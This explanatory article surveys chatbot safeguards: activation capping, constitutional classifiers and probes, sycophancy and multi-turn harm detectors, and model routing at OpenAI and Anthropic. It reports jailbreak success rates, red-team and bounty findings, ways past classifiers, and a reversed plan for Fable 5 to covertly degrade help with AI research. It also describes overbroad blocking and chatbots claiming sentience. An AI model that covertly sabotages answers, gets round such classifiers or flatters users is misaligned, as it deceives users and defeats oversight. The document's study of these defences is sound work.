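The four tests of ability showed no overall loss, and some settings raised scores slightly. The tests covered instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), school mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). But the researchers chose the final setting by comparing many settings on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen one look a little better than it is.

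The 60% reduction from capping didn't bring the models back to their normal level of safety. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Cutting those rates by 60% would leave about 26% to 35%, whereas the same questions without a jailbreak drew harmful replies only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also tested capping on individual conversations. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama's reply endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama's reply pointed out signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These are selected cases, and a real user would have responded differently to the changed replies. The study included no frontier models and no models running in a reasoning mode, so the 60% figure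 is weak evidence of how capping would work in a leading commercial chatbot.

A follow-up, *Where is the Mind?* (2026), describes a small experiment that capped activations in Qwen 3 32B only while the model generated its own tokens, using one of Lu and colleagues' conversations. It reports that the replies stayed near the assistant end, while the activations for the user's messages followed much the same path with or without capping. If that holds more widely, operators could intervene less often by leaving the processing of user messages alone, but one conversation is too little evidence to rely on.

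### Side effects

Four benchmarks cover only a small part of what a chatbot does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes steering settings that passed the ability tests chosen to protect the model but still damaged abilities those tests did not cover. The good scores for capping are encouraging, but an operator would have to test it on the tasks its own users bring.

Steering a model towards harmless compliance or a particular style can also weaken its refusals, according to earlier work cited in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). That paper measured how steering one behaviour affected others, across 67 behaviours and three models, and found many unintended changes. Similarity between the behaviours' directions explained at most 23% of these effects. Other methods could forecast many of them, which would at least help an operator decide what to test first.

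A broader comparison suggests that a prompt is often the better tool. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making two small Gemma models express a given concept in their replies. They also measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No method that steers activations made replies express the concept more strongly than the best prompting method did without also causing more side effects overall. One of the strongest steering methods raised the expression score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but results on the normalised side-effect measures worsened by an average of 0.12.

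This doesn't settle whether capping is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues didn't test it, and adding a concept to harmless replies differs from keeping a model in its usual role when a user is trying to change that role, which may be when a prompt is least dependable. But their results do put the burden of proof on those who favour steering, particularly since its side effects generally grew with its strength. In languages other than English, the steered models still expressed the concept, but their replies became less fluent and less relevant.

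A more specific problem for capping is that the Assistant Axis differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the search for the axis in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Two separate searches in English found directions with a similarity of 0.969. The Spanish direction had a similarity of 0.911 to the English one, and the Swahili direction only 0.378.

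The limit set in English transferred badly to other languages. The model's ordinary state was on the safe side of the limit in English but on the wrong side in all 30 other languages, and it was furthest past the limit in the languages with the least text on the web. A cap set in English would therefore interfere with ordinary replies in Swahili but not in English. Yoo and colleagues inferred this from the activations and didn't run the cap, so its effect on the replies is unknown.

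Yoo and colleagues tested ordinary steering on 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, all combined with a role-play jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant end reduced the rate of useful help with those requests from 51.1% to 22.9%. With weak steering, a direction from the user's own language worked better than the English one by 1.8 percentage points, but with stronger steering the difference was not statistically significant. An operator could probably reuse the English direction to steer the model they tested, but would need to reset the capping limit for each language.

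Steering also requires access to the model's activations. A company that runs its own model has this access, as does anyone who downloads open weights, but a business that uses a model through an ordinary API usually gets only decoding settings. Whoever controls the software can turn steering off, and then the weights and context alone determine the activations.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Lu and colleagues called using such methods in live products an open challenge. Five months after their paper appeared, Anthropic listed steering, along with prompt changes and light fine-tuning, as a possible way to secretly limit Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, including requests about training infrastructure and AI chip design.

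Anthropic estimated in the original system card that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

In its revised card, Anthropic writes that prototypes of the safeguard led to repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 and to what looked like distress. It reports that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than was seen in the unmodified model. That finding comes from Anthropic's work on the model's welfare and doesn't show how the safeguard affected the accuracy of answers to harmless questions.

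Anthropic imposed the restriction because it believed Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical barrier would also stop the people most willing to break them.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the safeguard in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. It said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The argument has some force, because someone who sees every block can keep rephrasing a request until the blocks stop, and the usual defence is a broader detector that also catches more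 innocent people.

Critics objected first to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model for work in his own profession. He asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier, as it did for cybersecurity and biology, and suspected the company was protecting its market position. Willison objected to a model that would silently corrupt its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

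Others objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic would widen the imbalance of power by using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that the policy would hold back people developing AI for work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

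The secrecy also undermined Anthropic's best argument, that the safeguard would affect very few people. Users who don't know that a safeguard has weakened their answer can't report the mistake, and outsiders had no way to check the 0.03% figure. Far more people than the safeguard affected would have received a poor answer about machine learning from Fable 5, and all of them had reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

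Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to a weaker model. The company told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Harmless requests may therefore be switched to the weaker model more often than the hidden safeguard would have interfered with them, but users can see the switch and know to try again or look elsewhere.

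Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. In a note added to his article on 11 June, Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but wrote that the reversal did not fully repair the broken trust.

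## What do separate input and output classifiers stop?

Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard with classifiers, which do not change the guarded model's calculations. Separate input and output classifiers stop most attempts to obtain narrowly defined dangerous content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. They work less well when neither the request nor the reply looks dangerous on its own, and they are poorly suited to faults like flattery because flattery is much harder to define.

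### Two checkpoints

An input classifier scores the whole prompt for how likely it is to be harmful before the model replies. If the score passes the operator's threshold, the software blocks the request or sends it to another model. The classifier has to predict what the reply would contain. A question about the history of nerve gas, for example, could lead to a history lesson or to instructions for making the gas.

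An output classifier checks what the model writes. Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, so if the classifier ran only on the complete reply, the user would already have read everything. A streaming output classifier instead estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the score after each of four sentences is 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.62. The software cuts the reply off during the fourth sentence, and the user keeps the first three. The software stops the reply the first time the score crosses the threshold, even if the ending would have been harmless.

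*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a pair of classifiers. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. The permitted categories matter as much as the restricted ones, because without them a classifier tends to block anything related to a restricted subject.

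The researchers then had a language model without safety training write requests and replies for every category. They removed accidental refusals, translated and paraphrased the rest, and added machine-written jailbreak attempts and harmless text from contractors. They used this data to fine-tune language models to tell harmful content from harmless content. To block something new, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without retraining the chatbot's model.

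Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

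### What the first pair achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and no report contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

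On a sample of these attacks, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16%, and ordinary safety training reduced that only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The input classifier stopped most of the attacks that got past the model's own training, and the output classifier caught about three-quarters of the rest.

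But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues built a second system with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. It raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

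These results are promising, but the two best-known ones come from different systems. People spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The system with the 0.38% figure was tested only against automated attacks and covered only chemical weapons. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure is also based on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true rate could easily be 0.25% or 0.5%.

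The test also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its software had kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the output classifier flagged the reply. Operators need to test the whole system, because even a perfect classifier can't stop text that the software sends before acting on the flag.

### Reading the request and the reply together

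Separate input and output classifiers can miss harm that is apparent only when the request and response are read together. For example, an output classifier might receive only the sentence "Heat it gently for twenty minutes, then strain it." This could come from a soup recipe, and only the request establishes what "it" is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of Anthropic's first-generation system found attacks that exploited this weakness, although some of them also made the model noticeably worse at answering difficult science questions.

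The researchers' remedy is an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the preceding conversation. Their existing input classifier worked well for this when they gave it the reply too, so they didn't need to design a new kind of detector.

The designs were compared by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Attackers made more attempts on some systems than on others, so the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries is the fairest comparison.

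| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per thousand | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

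The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the comparison is based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust and the discoveries independent, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about one time in four. The two later systems also read requests and replies together, and their low rates make the improvement more believable, though Anthropic had changed some of the questions and the rewards by then.

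Attackers also needed less time to get past the separate classifiers. Four attacks on them got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find.

### Cheap checks first

The exchange classifier reads a lot of text, and it took 50% more computation to run than the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. It's acceptable for the small classifier to raise many false alarms, because they use some extra computation but don't block anyone.

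In this system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Together they used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. Newer classifier models and more efficient software brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4.

The final system makes the first check cheaper still by using a linear probe, which reads the activations of the guarded model itself. The model has to compute these anyway, so the probe needs only a weighted sum:

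p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h stands for the activations, w for the probe's learned weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that turns any number into a probability. With only two activations, h = (1.2, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the sum is 0.9 and the probability is about 0.71. Unlike activation capping, a probe reads the activations without changing them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

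A single unusual token can produce a high score by accident, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. When the average is high enough, the software runs a separate classifier and combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The combination did better than either detector alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. But a probe works on the activations of a particular model, so the company has to train a new one whenever it changes the model, while a separate classifier can protect several models.

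Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That overstates the gain from the new design, because the two figures come from systems with different rules and from different samples of traffic. The researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two-stage cascade without a probe. Its clearest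 advantage is that it needs little computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of what the guarded model uses.

The lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme is also weaker evidence than it may seem. No participant found one that got answers from the two-stage cascade as detailed as an unguarded model's. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme tests what a particular group of people can do in a limited time for a particular reward, so a better-equipped attacker may still succeed.

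### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, which makes 5,000 flags. Suppose also that 100 of the exchanges are truly harmful and the classifier catches 90 of those. (Both figures are assumptions, since nobody outside the company knows the real ones.) The other 4,910 flags are false positives:

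4,910 / 5,000 = 98.2%

The classifier's flags are mostly false because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to 1, not because the classifier is bad. It flags about 9 in 10 harmful exchanges and about 1 in 2,000 harmless ones, so a harmful exchange is about 1,800 times as likely to be flagged.

Raising the threshold would barely lower the share of flags that are false. If a stricter setting halved the false positives to 2,455 but caught only 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges, about 97% of the flags would still be false, and twice as many harmful exchanges would get through. An operator therefore shouldn't treat one flag as evidence that a user is dangerous, and has good reason to respond mildly, for instance by having a weaker model answer instead of banning the user.

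The 10 harmful exchanges that the classifier misses matter less if an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks for this reason. In a simple model of a ten-step process, someone with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step would get all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). The real risk is higher because people can often rephrase a question and try again.

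False positives also affect some users more than others. A weapons classifier will never block most people who use a chatbot for recipes or letters, but it may block a chemistry student every week. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than in ordinary traffic. For people whose work is closest to the forbidden subject, the rate can therefore be much higher than the 0.05% average.

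### Moving the boundary

Fable 5's biology classifier was an extreme case. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for other subjects while the company refined the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" was enough to switch a conversation to a weaker model.

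On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new version of the classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

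The announcement describes changes only to the classifier. On 6 August, Fable 5 could already explain a blood test, but many people who asked for an explanation got one from Opus 5 instead. After the update, more of them got Fable 5's answer, so the chatbot seemed better at biology even though Fable 5 had not learned anything new.

An 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't necessarily mean an 85% drop in mistakes, because fallbacks would also fall if the classifier simply became more lenient. Anthropic writes that it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research questions, but it gives no figure for how many the classifier misses. Anthropic's account of the retraining makes a real gain in accuracy plausible, but outsiders would need the miss rate before and after the update to confirm it.

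A developer can also make a classifier stricter. Earlier in the summer, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

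Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it knowingly blocks a safety margin. A classifier with a wide margin allows only requests that look very clearly safe, so someone who finds a minor way past it will probably reach only the harmless material inside the margin. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than any earlier model. This interrupted programmers and biologists more often, but the company judged it better than withholding the model from everyone for weeks or months.

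### What a rule can define

Anthropic has published the cybersecurity categories that its classifiers should recognise. Fable 5's classifiers should block ransomware and attacks on power grids, and allow debugging and installing security patches. Two categories in between cover work that can serve attackers or defenders. One example is penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. The text of a request can be the same whether it comes from a tester paid by the system's owner or from a criminal. Anthropic blocks such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

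Flattery almost always has this problem. "That's a brave decision" may be a fair comment on one plan and a dangerous one on another. To tell which, a classifier would have to assess the plan, and might need facts about the user's life that the user never mentioned. Even misuse is harder to detect when it is vaguely defined. *GAVEL*, a 2026 paper on monitoring activations, argues that detectors trained on broad categories such as "cybercrime" often produce many false positives, and proposes precise rules built from narrower elements instead.

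Flattery is also far more common than requests for weapons. If a chatbot flatters in 20% of its replies to questions about business plans, even a perfect classifier would block one reply in five, and the user would still need an answer. Here a classifier is more useful for choosing between several drafts, or for measuring whether another fix has worked, than for blocking replies.

Researchers have had some success detecting flattery, which they usually call sycophancy, by narrowing what they look for. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) defines it as a model abandoning a correct answer for an incorrect one. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes probes that look for the sentences in a model's reasoning that tie it to the user's wrong answer, while the model is still writing. The researchers tested these probes on four fairly small reasoning models. *Detecting and Controlling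 Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports 98.3% accuracy for simple classifiers that read a model's activations, compared with 60.0% to 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the text.

These results suggest that activations contain information about flattery that a reader of the text can miss. But the first two papers depend on questions with a known correct answer, and there is none for a question like whether a woman should put her savings into her cousin's restaurant. Accuracy on a test set is also a poor guide to false positives in ordinary traffic, where the mix of conversations is different.

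### Harm that builds up slowly

Some harm doesn't appear in any single message. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers to write scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks and mentions five signs of trouble. No single sign amounts to a crisis, but together they should worry a listener. The researchers put all five signs into one message or spread them over a 21-turn conversation. The support workers set the standard for a good response.

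GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 68–97% to 59–87%. The study tested the models' replies rather than classifiers, but a detector that judges one message at a time would have the same difficulty, because each message in the spread-out version is nearly harmless.

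Giving the detector the whole conversation solves only part of the problem. An exchange classifier can already read earlier turns, but Anthropic trained its version to look for weapons content, and nobody has an equally clear rule for when encouragement becomes harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which deals with cyberattacks, also reports that existing probes performed poorly in the shift from short texts to long ones. Google needed new designs to handle this shift before it put probes into Gemini.

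Detection may matter most in long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and such claims were much more frequent in longer conversations. Because the sample includes only people who reported harm, it can't show how common such claims are among users in general.

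Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, describe a Microsoft system that checks a chatbot's replies for eight narrow behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, or asking the user to stay because it would be lonely. The system doesn't try to detect psychological harm, because that depends on the user. Flattery as such isn't on the list, and the nearest item is a promise to agree with the user whatever happens, which is much easier to recognise than flattery.

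Their best detector is also a cascade, with a simple classifier first and a large language model as the judge. On replies labelled by a person, 86% of its flags were right (a precision of 0.86) and it found 76% of the cases (a recall of 0.76), averaged over the eight behaviours. All the detectors did worst on claims of emotion, perhaps because they resemble ordinary politeness.

The precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers built their test data to contain many examples of these behaviours. The cascade flagged 1.5% of 10,066 ordinary replies from WildChat, about 30 times the rate of Anthropic's weapons classifier. That figure is uncertain, because the cascade is supposed to flag a reply only if the judge also flags it, yet the judge on its own flagged only 0.4%.

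A pattern of flags may be more informative than a single flag. In 705 conversations from people with delusion-related chats, a chatbot that had just claimed to have emotions was about 3.6 times as likely as average to do it again in its next reply. A chatbot that had just encouraged attachment was 7.3 times as likely as average to do so again. An operator could therefore watch for clusters of flags and ignore isolated ones. Akpinar and colleagues haven't yet shown which clusters predict harm to users, and they warn against using flags to judge individual people.

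Others try to follow the direction of a conversation. Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, propose a real-time detector that estimates how a model's reply shifts the emotional state of a dialogue, including shifts that a filter for toxic language would miss. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes software that scores the user's latest message for delusional language and conditions the chatbot's next reply on that score. In the paper's tests, this slowed or reversed the rise in delusional language across several families of models.

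That approach uses a detector to change the reply instead of blocking it. This is probably the better use for harm that builds slowly, because a sudden refusal could leave a distressed person with no answer. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) adds a reason to intervene early. It found that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages was the dominant influence in the delusional conversations it modelled, so a harmful reply that the detector misses can shape the replies that follow.

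## What happens when a conversation is sent to a different model?

A detector can also trigger a router, which passes the message to another model. OpenAI has sent messages from people who seemed distressed to models it expected to respond with more care. Anthropic sends requests about subjects such as hacking and virology to models that are less capable of causing harm in those areas. In both cases the first model doesn't answer, but its weights and tendencies stay the same.

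Sending a distressed user's conversation to a second model helps only if that model gives a better reply than the first would have. Switching a dangerous request to a weaker model works as long as that model can't carry out the task, even if its answer is worse in every other way.

### OpenAI's safety routing

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where the system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected".

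OpenAI said it sends some conversations to reasoning models because those models spend longer on the context before they answer. It also reported that, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, connects the change to incidents in which ChatGPT validated users' delusions, and to a lawsuit over a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with it.

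On 27 September, users found that ChatGPT was switching models mid-conversation without notice, as The Decoder reported. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI had started testing a safety router (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that the router worked on one message at a time, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. But he described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress.

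In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. Technical data from the service recorded which model had produced each reply, and some replies came from one labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". GPT-5 answered the request "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", in which Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot.

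This is good evidence that the router diverted some messages that showed no sign of distress. It's weaker evidence about why, because both requests came from ongoing conversations and the router might have reacted to earlier messages. The evidence also comes from one user, who treats the chatbot as a character, so it doesn't show how often the router diverted other people's messages.

Many paying users objected that they had chosen one model and received another. Nield noted in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off, and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others asked OpenAI to let paying customers disable the router, according to The Decoder. Lex argued that OpenAI was delivering a different product from the one people had selected, which might be a deceptive practice under Australian consumer law.

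The claim that OpenAI had hidden the router is overstated, because the company had announced almost four weeks earlier that it would override the user's choice of model. But that announcement, made in a blog post, was about acute distress, and users still needed to be told when a switch happened. Without that notice, they would think to ask about a switch only if they already suspected one. A prominent warning might have felt like a rebuke to someone in distress, but a small label on the reply would have addressed much of the objection with little downside.

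On 3 October, OpenAI changed where it sent sensitive messages because it had retrained GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognise and respond to distress. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that the retrained model did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such conversations. Sensitive messages would now go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o, which gave people in distress a faster reply.

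### Evidence that the second model was better

Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported how clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies by the new GPT-5 and by GPT-4o in difficult conversations. The new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance on the chatbot.

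These results support sending such messages from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5, but even a router that caught every one of these conversations would have left 48% to 61% of the undesired replies in place. OpenAI had picked conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the remaining share could be quite different in ordinary use.

OpenAI also ran the comparison itself, using clinicians from a network it had assembled, who agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. More importantly, the clinicians compared two models, not ChatGPT with and without its router, so their ratings don't account for distressed people whom the router missed or people who stopped talking when the chatbot's tone suddenly changed. Lex's test was independent of OpenAI, but it recorded where messages went, not whether users were better off.

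### What became of the router

OpenAI soon reduced its use of automatic switching. On 11 December 2025, it stopped sending harder questions from free and Go users to a reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Those users then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* adds that OpenAI also stopped forwarding messages that showed distress, because the new default model scored better on safety tests.

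OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that many of the complaints were about, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). OpenAI did not change its API at the time, so developers could still call GPT-4o. Months of routing in ChatGPT had not altered the model.

In mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described a router that could pass complex tasks from Instant to Thinking, and a setting that turned this off. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users on most paid plans chose a model and a level of thinking themselves. ChatGPT may still change models when someone reaches a usage limit, and business customers have a setting that allows extra thinking automatically. The guide does not describe any rerouting of conversations when a user is in distress.

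That omission doesn't prove that no such routing exists, because OpenAI's model release notes first mentioned the safety router about a week after users had found it. But OpenAI's other publications also suggest that the company now relies mainly on the model the user is already talking to. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described training ChatGPT's models to detect and respond to warning signs themselves.

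### Falling back to a weaker model

OpenAI has also used routing to limit access to dangerous abilities. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it sent traffic that looked like high-risk hacking to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety* that legitimate work might sometimes trigger the switch. At first, many of the checks applied to whole accounts, and people could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI introduced notices of the switch in a test version of one program before adding them elsewhere.

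Anthropic built fallbacks into Claude Fable 5 from the start. Under its launch rule of 9 June 2026, every request that triggered a fallback went to Claude Opus 4.8. Based on early data, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

The rules have since changed, so launch reports that name Opus 4.8 as the only fallback are out of date. The table gives the rules for Anthropic's apps in October 2026. They come from two Anthropic support pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* (16 October version) and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* (23 October version).

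| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5 | From Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Some frontier AI development | An Opus model | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

Where a conversation is sent depends on what each model can do. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research projects that could pose a serious risk, so Fable 5's biology questions can go to Opus 5. Opus 5's hacking abilities are strong enough that Anthropic has safeguards on them, so requests for attack tools go to the older Opus 4.8. Since the August update, fewer biology questions are redirected.

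When a conversation switches to a different model, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. Text the user never typed may cause the switch, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the app's memory of earlier chats. For example, a security report attached to an innocent question could trigger it.

After a fallback, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches models. The flagged request stays in the context, so Anthropic warns that going back to the stronger model may trigger another fallback. Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings, but the classifiers keep running. When they flag a message, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model.

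Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (24 November 2026 version), a flagged request returns a refusal, with the category of the problem if there is one. The API reports this refusal as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only errors won't notice it. Developers can let Anthropic choose the second model or name up to three themselves. For Fable 5, the choice is limited to Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

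For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later requests that allow fallbacks directly to the second model. Anthropic does this to reduce cost, because the first model would predictably decline again on every turn. The apps probably stay on the weaker model for the same reason, though Anthropic doesn't give one on its support pages.

### How routing can fail

A simple formula shows what routing depends on:

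bad replies = c × b₂ + (1 − c) × b₁

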